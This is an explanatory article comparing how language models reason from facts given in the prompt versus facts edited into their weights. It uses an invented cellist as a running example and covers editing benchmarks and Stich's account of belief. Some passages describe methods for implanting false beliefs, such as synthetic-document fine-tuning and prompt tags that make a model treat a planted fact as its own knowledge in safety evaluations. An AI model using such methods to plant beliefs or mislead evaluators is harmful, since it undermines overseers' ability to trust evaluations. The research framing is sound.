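# Do language models reason better with facts given in the prompt than with facts edited into their weights?

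## What does it take for a new fact to be integrated, and how is a model given one?

A large language model predicts how a text will continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It makes these predictions using its weights, billions of numbers set by training on an enormous body of text. Its stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights when the prompt, the text it reads before answering, contains nothing relevant. This knowledge goes out of date as governments fall and people marry or move abroad, and retraining the whole model after each change would cost far too much. Researchers in knowledge editing look for cheaper ways to give a model a new fact. The two broad approaches are to state the fact in the prompt or to change the weights.

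For some years, researchers judged an edit by whether the model repeated the new fact and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Two 2023 benchmarks also tested whether the model could answer questions that depend on the new fact. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model edited to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) applies the same standard to family relations: if Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Both papers found models that could recite an edited fact and still fail on questions that depended on it. Whether it makes a difference if a fact is given in the prompt or edited into the weights matters in practice to anyone who has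 to keep a model current. It also bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind, about what separates a belief from information that is merely stored in a system.

### One fact about Lena Hart

Take an invented cellist, Lena Hart, who used to be a citizen of Canada and is now a citizen of Japan. Suppose that the model's training text mentioned her often enough for the model to have picked up the old citizenship. Zhong and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), and an edit as the replacement of the object, o → o\*. Her change of citizenship then looks like this:

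(Lena Hart, country of citizenship, Canada → Japan)

Each relation has a template sentence, such as "[S] is a citizen of" for citizenship. The edit succeeds in the narrowest sense if the model continues "Lena Hart is a citizen of" with "Japan". In symbols, the condition is f\*(t_r(s)) = o\*, where f\* is the edited model and t_r(s) is the template with the subject filled in.

The notation is convenient but leaves much unspecified. People can hold two citizenships, so Cohen and colleagues distinguish an edit that replaces an object from one that adds an object to a list, as when someone gains a sibling. The arrow in the triple shows that Hart is no longer a Canadian citizen, but not where she lives or which languages she speaks, so a model that still places her home in Toronto has made no mistake. These gaps become serious with larger facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues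 (2025) tried to make a model accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but that sentence alone doesn't specify whether a year on Earth keeps its length. They therefore wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, including background and some of the implications.

### Putting the fact in the prompt, or in the weights

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt, such as "Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan," and leaves the weights unchanged. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes the simplest version, which puts the new facts before the question and relies on attention to use them. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The size of the prompt limits how many facts it can hold, so with large collections of edits, a retrieval system must first select the relevant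 ones.

The wording of the prompt varies a great deal from study to study. Cohen and colleagues open their prompts with "Imagine that", because an invented edit may contradict what is stored in the weights. Read literally, the phrase is a request to reason from a statement without believing it. Slocum and colleagues instead had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that produced the most belief in the false fact. The literature uses one name for results from both set-ups, although only the second is designed to persuade the model that the fact is true.

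Weight editing gives the model the fact by changing its parameters, so the prompt need not mention Japan. One form is the targeted edit, a small computed change to chosen weights that is meant to alter one fact. *EvoEdit* (2025) summarises three recurring methods of this kind. ROME finds the modules in the model's middle layers that mediate the fact and adjusts their weights to favour the new object. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit, built for long runs of edits, confines each change to directions that leave earlier knowledge unchanged.

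Such an edit has a narrow target. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT puts random prefixes in front of the template sentence and calculates its change from the probability of the new object at the end. For Hart, the edit is calculated to make "Japan" likely after "Lena Hart is a citizen of", without taking into account related facts about Tokyo, passports or elections.

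Fine-tuning trains the model further on new text, here text that states the new fact. It too can be weak or strong. Zhong and colleagues used a weak version as a baseline, adjusting a single layer and keeping the change to the weights small. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used a stronger version, training on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer so that the model would learn the fact rather than one particular wording.

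Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on many generated documents that all presuppose the new fact. Slocum and colleagues generated academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, and trained the openly available Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. For Hart, the collection might include a concert review that mentions her naturalisation in passing, an interview about her first Japanese election, and a festival programme that lists her among the Japanese soloists. Such documents contain many consequences of the fact as well as the fact itself, which complicates any comparison because a model trained on them may produce an inference that was already in its training text. Slocum and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer to AlphaEdit by breaking their long description into single-sentence claims and editing in each one, so the targeted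 edits in their study also consisted of more than one triple.

A recent method combines the two routes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it was about, inside a tag. They then used the same tag in the prompt to present a fact that training had not covered. The model gets this fact only from the prompt, but training has changed how it treats whatever the tag contains. Success with this method is therefore weak evidence of what a model without this training does with an ordinary prompt.

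### Answering at once, and answering in steps

Suppose someone asks the edited model for the capital of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. Japan, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. Under direct answering, the model writes no intermediate reasoning, so it must get from Hart to Japan and from Japan to Tokyo inside its layers before the first word of the answer appears. With chain of thought, the model first writes out its intermediate reasoning, in this case that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan and that the capital of Japan is Tokyo.

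Whether a model can write out its reasoning matters more here than in most comparisons of language models. Once the model has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", that sentence is part of the text it reads to produce the next word, so the edited fact is now in the context as well as in the weights. Balesni and colleagues make this point about the bridge entity (here, Japan), which chain of thought turns into a token that the model can read as input. The model then only has to answer a one-step question about Japan. A test that allows written reasoning can therefore show that the model retrieved the edited fact at the right moment, but not that it can combine that fact with another using its weights alone.

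Balesni and colleagues measured how large the effect can be by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asking where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly, and with chain of thought they also did well on questions that required both. Without chain of thought, their accuracy on those questions was at chance. However, Llama 3 8B had some success without chain of thought when both facts were in the prompt, when they had appeared in the same training document, or when one was new and the other came from pretraining, the original large-scale training. Hart's case is of the last kind, because the model learned the capital of Japan in pretraining and her edited citizenship is new.

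Zhong and colleagues tested a small model, GPT-J, on multi-hop questions before and after editing its weights with ROME, using the unedited model as a control. On their benchmark of counterfactual edits, the unedited model answered 40.5% of the questions correctly, and 39.5% with chain of thought. The edited model answered 7.4% correctly, and 19.9% with chain of thought. Chain of thought didn't help with the model's original knowledge but more than doubled its score on edited facts, as one would expect if the written steps made up for something missing in the edit. The difference was less clear on their second dataset, of real changes in the world, where chain of thought also raised the unedited model's score, from 34.3% to 46.8%.

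Direct answering has also improved since those experiments. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. All the questions used facts that models already know. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The failures of 2023 and 2024 are therefore poor evidence about what current models can do with stored knowledge. They are still evidence about edited facts in the models of that time, and the gains may not carry over to edited facts, since a model that can combine two facts it learned in training may still fail when one of the facts was recently edited in.

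Distinguishing the two conditions also helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Sutradhar and Roger measured belief only with reasoning switched on, while Balesni and colleagues obtained their chance-level scores with reasoning ruled out, so a high figure in one paper and a low figure in the other can both be correct.

### Stich's two marks of belief

None of this yet gives a standard for how far the effects of a new fact should extend. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the worry that a model's internal states might represent the world without meeting the minimum requirements for belief, because minds that have beliefs also contain other kinds of representational states. The paper raises this worry about the argument that a model which answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France knows the capital, and therefore has a belief, since knowledge is a kind of belief.

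The philosopher Stephen Stich had drawn that boundary decades before in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). He used the term subdoxastic for states that carry information and help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples is an experiment in which men saw two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They regularly found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils and influenced their judgement. Stich concedes that intuition is weaker here than in his other examples, since some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but he still finds a strong inclination not to call the state a belief.

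Stich traces this intuition to two features that beliefs have and subdoxastic states lack. The first is access, meaning that a normal, attentive and cooperative adult who believes that p will generally say so when asked, and can become conscious of the belief. The second is inferential integration. Beliefs produce further beliefs, and given suitable additional beliefs, almost any belief can play a part in reaching almost any other, which is why he calls them "inferentially promiscuous".

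His best-known illustration concerns grammar. Assume, as many linguists did, that competent speakers store the rules of their language in some part of the mind that handles speech. (Stich himself suspected that the assumption was false, and made it for the sake of the example.) Let r be one such rule. A speaker has r in store, and it helps her to understand sentences and to tell good ones from bad. She now comes to believe, perhaps from reading a journal, that if r holds then Noam Chomsky, the linguist, is seriously mistaken. Logically she has everything she needs:

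r

if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken

therefore, Chomsky is seriously mistaken

She does not draw that conclusion, because the stored rule does not combine with her belief in the conditional. A linguist who believes r outright, even wrongly, would probably draw the conclusion as soon as she accepted the conditional. The content is the same in both cases, but the range of other thoughts it can combine with is different.

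Stich calls subdoxastic states inferentially impoverished, meaning that they lead to a narrow, specialised set of conclusions. The stored grammar rule, for example, may well contribute, by something like inference, to a judgement that a given sentence is ungrammatical. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and a few correct answers from an edited model show little about whether it has integrated the fact. A fact that reliably yields "Japan" after one sort of sentence, and perhaps "Tokyo" after another, could still resemble the grammar rule, so the variety of the conclusions matters more than their number.

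The standard is also more forgiving than it may sound. Stich grants that people do not draw every inference open to them, that many of the inferences they do draw are invalid, and that some permissible inferences may be psychologically impossible. Someone who believes that p, and learns that if p then q, "may well" come to believe that q. A model that misses one consequence of Hart's new citizenship has not thereby shown that the fact is isolated. The sensible comparison is with facts that the same model learned in the ordinary way. If it chains those 40% of the time, 40% is the figure to hold an edited fact to. (Whether even this relaxed standard asks too much, of people as well as models, is a question for the discussion of belief.)

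In people, Stich's two marks, access and integration, go together. He closes his paper by wondering why, with a hunch that it is no accident. In edited language models the two seem to separate, because a model can often report a new fact but rarely reason from it. After editing with ROME, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain, when asked for each one alone, in 84.6% of Zhong and colleagues' test cases, but it answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions directly. The ability to report a fact is only part of what Stich meant by access. He also had conscious awareness in mind, which no benchmark measures. A comparison of prompts and weights therefore has to rely mostly on integration.

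### What a fact combines with, and what changes with it

Integration covers two abilities that are easily confused. Inferential promiscuity is a belief's ability to combine with almost any other belief to support further conclusions. Holistic integration means that when one belief changes, related beliefs change with it and unrelated ones don't. Researchers can test promiscuity by supplying a new premise and checking whether the model draws the conclusion that follows, and holistic integration by changing the fact and checking the model's other beliefs.

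A system can have a good measure of holistic integration with no promiscuity. In a spreadsheet, for example, changing Hart's citizenship could automatically and correctly update the cells for her country's capital, her head of government and her passport, while leaving her date of birth alone. But the spreadsheet could do nothing with a premise that its maker had not foreseen. The reverse case is a model that reasons without error from "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" whenever a second premise is given alongside it, but names the prime minister of Canada when a user asks in passing who heads her government.

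Cohen and colleagues give holistic integration a definition that experimenters can use. They treat the model's knowledge as a set of triples. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other triples that the model must add, alter or delete to match the world after the edit, and the edit's severity is the size of that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the city's language. Giving the singer Prince one more sibling has a smaller effect. Hart's naturalisation has fairly low severity. The model must update the capital, continent and head of state of her country while preserving the facts about her mother, birthplace and profession.

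Two of the six criteria in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, test whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. When an edit gives Prince a new sibling, preservation tests whether the model still names his earlier siblings, and relation specificity tests whether it still names the same mother. Without these checks, an edit that made the model answer "Japan" to every question about Hart would look like a success.

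### The standard as a set of tests

Stich's standard, with the holistic requirement added, translates into questions that anyone could put to a model after giving it the new fact.

| Test | Question or task | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | What is the capital of the country of which Lena Hart is a citizen? | Tokyo |
| Logical consequences | Is Lena Hart still a citizen of Canada? | No |
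| Reversal | Which cellist gave up Canadian citizenship for Japanese? | Lena Hart |
| Distant tasks | Draft the travel clause of her contract for a concert in Toronto. | A clause that treats her as a foreign visitor to Canada |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Reliable sources list her as Canadian. | The model keeps to Japan |
| Arbitrary premise | If Lena Hart is Japanese, the museum's east door is green; if she is Canadian, it is red. What colour is the door? | Green |

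The new fact can be either the first or the second link in a chain. In the table, it is the first link and the capital of Japan is the second. RippleEdits also tests the reverse, where the subject of the edit is the bridge entity, as in a question about which country the soloist on a certain recording is a citizen of, when the soloist is Hart. Either way, the model must already know the other link. A model that had never learned the capital of Japan would fail the table's question for a reason unrelated to the edit about Hart. This requirement fits Stich's formula, in which a belief leads to others only when combined with suitable further beliefs. Both benchmarks respect it. Zhong and colleagues discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall before editing, and Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken hold.

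Citizenship has fewer logical consequences than many other relations. RippleEdits draws on symmetric relations, such as being a sibling, and transitive ones, such as being located somewhere, but citizenship is neither. The new fact does imply that Japan has at least one citizen named Hart and, given how the example describes the change, that Hart is no longer Canadian.

Testing reversal also requires care. "Name a citizen of Japan" has well over a hundred million correct answers, so the question has to describe Hart closely enough to single her out. The test is worth including because a model trained on a statement in one direction tends to fail when a question approaches it from the other, even though the answer follows logically. Because of this "reversal curse", Balesni and colleagues always presented their paired facts in logical order.

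Slocum and colleagues divided distant tasks into three kinds, which can serve as templates here. To test the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. None of the requests mentioned the fact. Equivalent tasks for Hart would be a form that fills in her passport details, advice on which consulate to ring if she loses her documents in Brazil, and an estimate of the hours she will spend on visas next season.

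How to score such tasks is open to dispute. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a failure if it acts on the fact but names the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the reasoning. They use this rule because they want a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge during a safety evaluation, but it is too strict for measuring integration. A person who says "I read this morning that Hart has become Japanese, so she will need a visa" has drawn the right inference even though they mention where they learned the fact.

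Challenge is the one test with no clear root in Stich's account. Slocum and colleagues challenge the model in several ways, including a four-turn debate in which a second model points out contradictions, and an instruction saying that the model has just been trained on something false. Holding firm suggests that the fact is more than a passing assumption. But beliefs are also supposed to respond to evidence, and on Stich's account they are inferred from other beliefs as well as used to infer them. If an official register showed that Hart was still Canadian, a model with a well-integrated belief would revise it. A model that still answered Japan would score higher on the test, even though its belief would be less well integrated.

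The arbitrary premise is Stich's Chomsky example with the names changed. It is the purest test of promiscuity because no training text could have linked Hart's citizenship to the colour of a door, and it has no counterpart among the criteria of RippleEdits or the chains of *MQUAKE*. The test needs both conditionals. With only the first in the prompt, a model could answer "green" by copying the end of the sentence, without using any information about Hart. With both, the prompt contains two colours, and the right one depends on her citizenship. Even then, a model could pass by merely supposing that Hart is Japanese, just as a reader who was only pretending she is would choose the green door.

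## Do new facts combine with known ones in multi-hop questions?

Chaining is the easiest of the tests to run in bulk, because researchers can generate thousands of chains from a database and score the answers automatically. In the experiments below, recent models chain facts from the prompt almost without error over two or three steps. They chain facts from their weights much less reliably, and they tend to do worst with facts newly edited into the weights, unless they can write out the steps. The results come from different models and years, so this ranking is better established than the size of the gaps.

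### How MQuAKE makes and scores its questions

Zhong and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They kept 37 common relations and the most common entities, then linked entities into chains of two, three or four steps. One chain links the actor Kamal Haasan to India, his country of citizenship, and then India to its capital, New Delhi. For each chain, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote three differently worded questions that named the first entity and asked for the last.

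The researchers then changed one or more facts along the chain and worked out the new answer. In the larger, counterfactual part of the benchmark, the changes are invented and often absurd. For example, Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang, and the official language of Helsinki is Black Speech, a language from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. A smaller part uses real changes, with one edit per question.

One score measures whether the edited model recalls the new fact, a second whether it recalls every fact in the chain when asked for each alone, and a third whether it answers the multi-hop question. The third is generous, since it credits a model that answers any one of the three wordings correctly, even if the model reached the answer by wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023), which proposes a later editing method, adds a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. That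 score needs written steps, so it can't be applied to direct answering.

The best-known results are for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model released in 2021, and are now mostly of historical interest. Zhong and colleagues reported that its accuracy fell from 40.5% to 7.4% when it answered directly. They also reported that, after editing with ROME, it answered 37.3% of two-hop questions and 7.7% of four-hop questions correctly when using chain of thought. These two sets of figures often appear together, and the chain-of-thought scores are easily mistaken for direct-answering scores.

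Longer chains also contain more edited facts, so the fall from 37.3% to 7.7% is not purely an effect of length. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the benchmark by a group led by a different Zhong, reports that a two-hop case in the corrected dataset contains about 1.5 edited facts on average and a four-hop case about 3.1. All four facts are edited in 313 of the 729 four-hop cases. Each additional edit gives the editing method another chance to fail, and the published scores don't separate this effect from that of length.

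Accuracy also depends on which link the edit changes. Suppose Lena Hart has always been Japanese, and the edit moves Japan's capital to Kyoto. If the model is asked for the capital of Hart's country, the answer is the word that the edit trained it to produce. In the original example, where the edit changes her citizenship, the new object "Japan" is only a bridge, and the model must go on from it to another fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found that 241 of 300 two-hop test cases from MQuAKE end in the edited object. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on the new facts, answered 81–89% of such questions correctly, but only about 30% of those where the edited object was the bridge. Most of the two-hop questions are therefore weaker tests of whether a model can draw further conclusions from a new fact.

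*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates its GPT-J questions into 240 with the edited fact in the first hop and 359 with it in the second. A single average over both groups is hard to interpret and can mislead in either direction. Fine-tuning does well when the edited fact is in the last hop, but targeted edits may not. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* attributes their multi-hop failures to changing shallow layers when later hops draw on deeper ones.

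### Keeping the edits as text

Zhong and colleagues' own remedy, MeLLo, does not change the weights. It stores each edit as a sentence outside the model and searches these sentences at each step of the question. When asked for the capital of Hart's country, the model first writes a subquestion ("What country is Lena Hart a citizen of?") and a tentative answer from its weights, Canada. A retrieval system then finds the stored sentence most similar to the subquestion, which should be the one about her Japanese citizenship. The model compares this sentence with its tentative answer and, because they conflict, changes its answer to Japan. It then writes the next subquestion, about the capital of Japan. No stored edit is relevant to this subquestion, but retrieval still returns the most similar sentence, so the model has to detect that the sentence is irrelevant and keep its tentative answer,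 Tokyo.

On the counterfactual questions in the uncorrected dataset, MeLLo with Vicuna-7B scored 20.3% when the store held the edits for one case at a time, 11.9% with 100 cases, and 10.2% with all 3,000. On the real changes, which are mostly two-hop, it scored 84.4% with one case and 51.3% with all cases. The 20.3% is hardly better than the 19.9% that GPT-J reached with ROME and chain of thought, although the two results come from different models and different versions of the dataset.

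Zhong, Lu and colleagues describe two cases in which the method failed because retrieval returned an irrelevant fact. One question asked about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and the store contained an edit naming Parag Agrawal. Retrieval instead returned a sentence about CBS and Steve Jobs, and the model continued with Elon Musk, the answer stored in its weights. The other question was about the film *Premam*, and no edit was relevant to its first step. Retrieval returned a false statement that Carnatic music comes from Poland, and the model went on to look for the capital of Poland. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call this kind of hop-by-hop pipeline brittle because one small retrieval error can make it fail.

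A better store for the edits helps a great deal. The auditors' own method, GWalk, keeps the edits as triples and matches the entity first, then the relation. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 71.5% of the repaired counterfactual questions with all 3,000 cases edited at once. That is encouraging for anyone who has to keep a model current, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model combines new facts with known ones. The model splits the question into relations and answers each step, while a program looks up the edits and carries the answers forward. MeLLo leaves more to the model, but each subquestion still needs only one fact.

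### Which conclusions survive the audit

The auditors found five kinds of fault in the 3,000 counterfactual cases that most papers use. Zhong and colleagues have since released a corrected version that removes two of the five kinds.

| Fault | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| An edit from one case changes the right answer to another edited case | 998 cases when all are edited, none when one is | Removed |
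| Two cases contain contradictory edits | 3 cases | Removed |
| An edit changes the right answer to an unedited case | 2,013 cases when 100 are edited, none when one is | 1,643 cases when 100 are edited, none when one is |
| The question leaves out a link of its chain | 672 cases | 633 cases |
| Duplicates | 4 cases | 17 cases |

In an example of the first fault, one case changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech. Another case asks who created the official language of the city where the games studio Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is Helsinki, and the case's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish. With both edits in force, the right answer is Tolkien, who created Black Speech, but the answer key has Shakespeare. For the missing link, the auditors cite a chain that runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion. All three wordings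 of the question ask only for Mohler's religion. If an edit changes his employer, the expected answer changes too, but the question doesn't mention the employer, so the model has no basis for changing its answer.

The main finding about ROME still holds because it comes from editing one case at a time, where cases can't collide. In the original version of Zhong and colleagues' paper, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 43.4% before editing to 7.6% after. In the corrected version, it fell from 40.5% to 7.4%. Some questions still have a missing link, but they can't explain the drop. Even if the edited model got all 633 of them wrong only because of the missing link, its roughly 222 correct answers would be 9.4% of the sound questions.

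Comparisons that apply many edits at once are in worse shape. With all 3,000 cases edited, GWalk on Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.6% on the original dataset and 71.4% once the auditors had removed the collisions between edited cases. Nothing about the method had changed. A paper that used the original questions and reported a decline as edits piled up may have been measuring errors in the answer key. (Weak methods hardly moved. MeLLo on Vicuna-7B, with 1,000 cases edited, went from 14.4% to 14.6%.)

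Editing the weights also sometimes works better than keeping the edits as text. The auditors compared MeLLo, which keeps edits as text, with MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to compute each change to the weights, on a clean subset with 1,000 cases edited. On held-out edited questions, MeLLo scored 5.1% and MEND 7.3% with Vicuna-7B, while MeLLo scored 12.8% and MEND 7.0% with Mistral 7B. GWalk beat both methods on each model, scoring 29.1% with Vicuna-7B and 34.7% with Mistral 7B, so the quality of the retrieval and the model's ability to follow the procedure seem to matter at least as much as where the fact is stored.

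Some very low scores in the audit are weak evidence about whether a fact in a prompt of sensible length combines with others. ROME scored under 1% in total on three models once 100 or more cases were edited. That total includes questions the edits should have left alone, so the accumulated edits had probably damaged the models generally. Two methods that put all the edits into the prompt also scored under 1% on Vicuna-7B. The auditors think that the model failed to follow the format of the worked examples. With more edits, the prompts grew until the hardware ran out of memory.

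### Facts learned by fine-tuning

MQuAKE's questions are about real people and places, so a model may have seen some of the original two-hop answers in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues ruled that out with their invented couples and birthplaces, such as Russ, married to Hay, who was born in Showing. The training data contained both facts for all 693 chains. For 450 of them, it also contained the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written reasoning. The researchers kept the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains for the test.

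The models therefore scored at chance even after training on 13,500 examples of a two-hop question answered directly. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers could also check how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. It was about the same as for answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the correct answer wasn't a close second that a little more training might have brought to the top. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) derives a matching result mathematically: a model trained separately on A → B and B → C does not learn to predict C directly from A.

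Llama's success with two facts from the same training document may not mean that it combined them. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the same text, the model can learn a direct link between them without using Hay. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples came between the two sentences.

The experiment closest to Hart's case combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 small sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and knew the real one about 65% of the time. Without chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. A model can't work out the answer without knowing the real fact, so 65% is roughly the most it could have scored,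 and it reached a little under a third of that. Shi's result for questions with an edited bridge was similar, at 30%, on another dataset and with three models that include Llama 3 8B.

So a model can sometimes combine a fact learned by fine-tuning with another fact, at least when the first leads to something the model already knows well. Llama knew Scala from pretraining, whereas Hay was only a name that the fine-tuning had attached to two facts. That may be why one kind of chain sometimes worked and the other never did, but Balesni and colleagues found the difference surprising and didn't explain it. A fair guess is that a model of this size, answering directly after an edit to Hart's citizenship, would sometimes answer Tokyo but usually wouldn't.

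### Written reasoning moves the fact into the context

The same fine-tuned models did well with chain of thought on the multi-hop questions they had failed when answering directly. When a model writes that Russ is married to Hay, it copies the stored fact into the context and can then use it for the second step.

When models write out their reasoning, a comparison of the two editing methods therefore largely compares a fact the user put in the context with one the model wrote there itself. The weight-edited model can still fail to write the new fact, or write the old one instead, but these are failures of recall.

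Models can have serious trouble recalling facts in the middle of a chain of reasoning. After editing with ROME, GPT-J kept only 18% of its original multi-hop score when answering directly and about half when using chain of thought, even though it could usually recall every fact in the chain when asked for each alone. Presumably the model recalls an edit more reliably when asked directly about Hart's citizenship than when it needs that fact halfway through a paragraph of reasoning.

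In Stich's terms, the model is using access to make up for poor integration. This suggests one way his two marks of belief could be connected, since a model that can report a fact can also write it out and then use it with the rest of what it knows. People also work things out in steps, so a fact used this way seems integrated enough for multi-hop questions. But these questions name the relation that the model has to look up ("the country of which Lena Hart is a citizen"). A request to draft her contract for Toronto doesn't mention citizenship, so the model has to realise unprompted that the fact is relevant before it can write it down.

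### ImplicitHop: the prompt against memory, with reasoning off

Because written reasoning may blur the comparison, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with it switched off. The models ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. One of the paper's two benchmarks uses Wikidata chains of up to six links, drawn from 30 relations that have a single correct value, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. The researchers discarded any chain whose ends a model could connect by a shortcut, such as a direct database link between two entities that were not adjacent in the chain.

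They tested the chains under three conditions. In the memory condition, the prompt contained only the question, and a chain counted only if the model could answer each link as a separate question. In the context condition, the prompt stated all the links but gave every entity an invented name, so memory could not help. It also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start. In the third condition, the prompt stated the links with their real names, among real decoys, so the model could use both memory and the prompt.

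The three models tested this way (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 100% of two-hop questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, and 37–64% from memory. With the facts in the prompt, they still answered at least 94% correctly at three hops. From memory, none got more than 12% right at four or more hops. Accuracy with the facts in the prompt also fell as hops were added, but later. Kimi dropped from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

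These results for facts in the prompt are much better than earlier work would suggest. Llama 3 8B had only partial success when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the prompt among ten decoy chains. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models tend to guess at random when distracting premises appear alongside the relevant ones. Differences in format may explain part of the contrast, but the newer models are also far larger, and the decoys no longer cause them difficulty on two-hop questions.

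The other benchmark is a warning against generalising from chains. Its prompt describes a random graph as a list of edges between nodes with meaningless two-letter labels. In the reported tests a graph had 50 to 60 nodes, with about three neighbours per node on average. The model then had to answer questions about the nodes exactly *k* steps from a starting node *a*, which Detkov and colleagues write as the set

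S_k(a) = {u : dist(a, u) = k}

where dist is the length of the shortest path. Asked to name one node in the set, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right 99–100% of the time at one step, 9–40% at two and 12–24% at three. Counting the nodes in the set and listing them went worse still, with at most 16% and 12% correct from two steps on. The other 12 models showed the same pattern.

In a random graph of this size, roughly eight nodes lie exactly two steps from the start, so randomly picking a node other than the start would be correct about 15% of the time. At three steps, it would be correct about a quarter of the time. By this rough calculation, the weakest model did no better than guessing at two steps, and none of the three models did better than guessing at three steps.

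The same models follow a two-link chain perfectly but fail on a graph because the graph requires a small search, and answering directly leaves no room to keep track of one. The chains have named relations with one correct value each, so there is only one way forward. In the graph, every node branches, the edges have no direction, and the model must rule out nodes that a shorter path also reaches. Facts in the prompt therefore combine very well along a path that the question spells out, but poorly when the model has to find the path. Stich's standard requires more than following a given path, since a belief should be able to combine with others in ways that nobody has laid out in advance.

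### Why it matters that the stored facts came from pretraining

ImplicitHop's memory condition tests facts the models learned in pretraining, probably from many documents in many wordings, rather than edited facts. Detkov and colleagues kept only chains in which the model could recall every link. These conditions favour stored knowledge, and some two-hop answers may have appeared in the training text, which would raise the memory score. Crude editing therefore can't explain the gap between 100% and 37–64%. Facts learned in pretraining, like edited ones, combine less readily than facts in the prompt.

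There are therefore two gaps, which the literature on editing tends to conflate. ImplicitHop measures the gap between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights, however they got there. GPT-J's collapse after editing with ROME is an example of the second gap, between facts learned in pretraining and facts edited in later. A fair test of an edit measures only this second gap. If the models in ImplicitHop could use an edited fact in half of its two-hop chains, that fact would be about as well integrated as their other stored facts, even though they would do better with the same fact in the prompt.

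The figures don't directly apply to in-context editing either, because the prompt in the context condition supplied every link. If the prompt supplies only the fact that Lena Hart is now Japanese, the model has to combine it with the capital of Japan, which it must recall from its weights. It may also have to override stored information that she is Canadian. ImplicitHop used invented names to avoid such conflicts.

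The third condition hints that models can combine facts from the prompt with facts from memory. When the prompt gave the facts with their real names, the models answered 36–71% of six-hop questions, against 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. They may have recalled some links in the chain and read the others from the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show which. The composition questions of RippleEdits provide more direct evidence, because the prompt states only the new fact. Zhong, Lu and colleagues reran these questions on Llama 2 7B with the edit in the first hop. On edits about popular entities, in-context editing scored 85.1% and ROME scored 37.4%.

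## Do the logical consequences of a new fact follow it?

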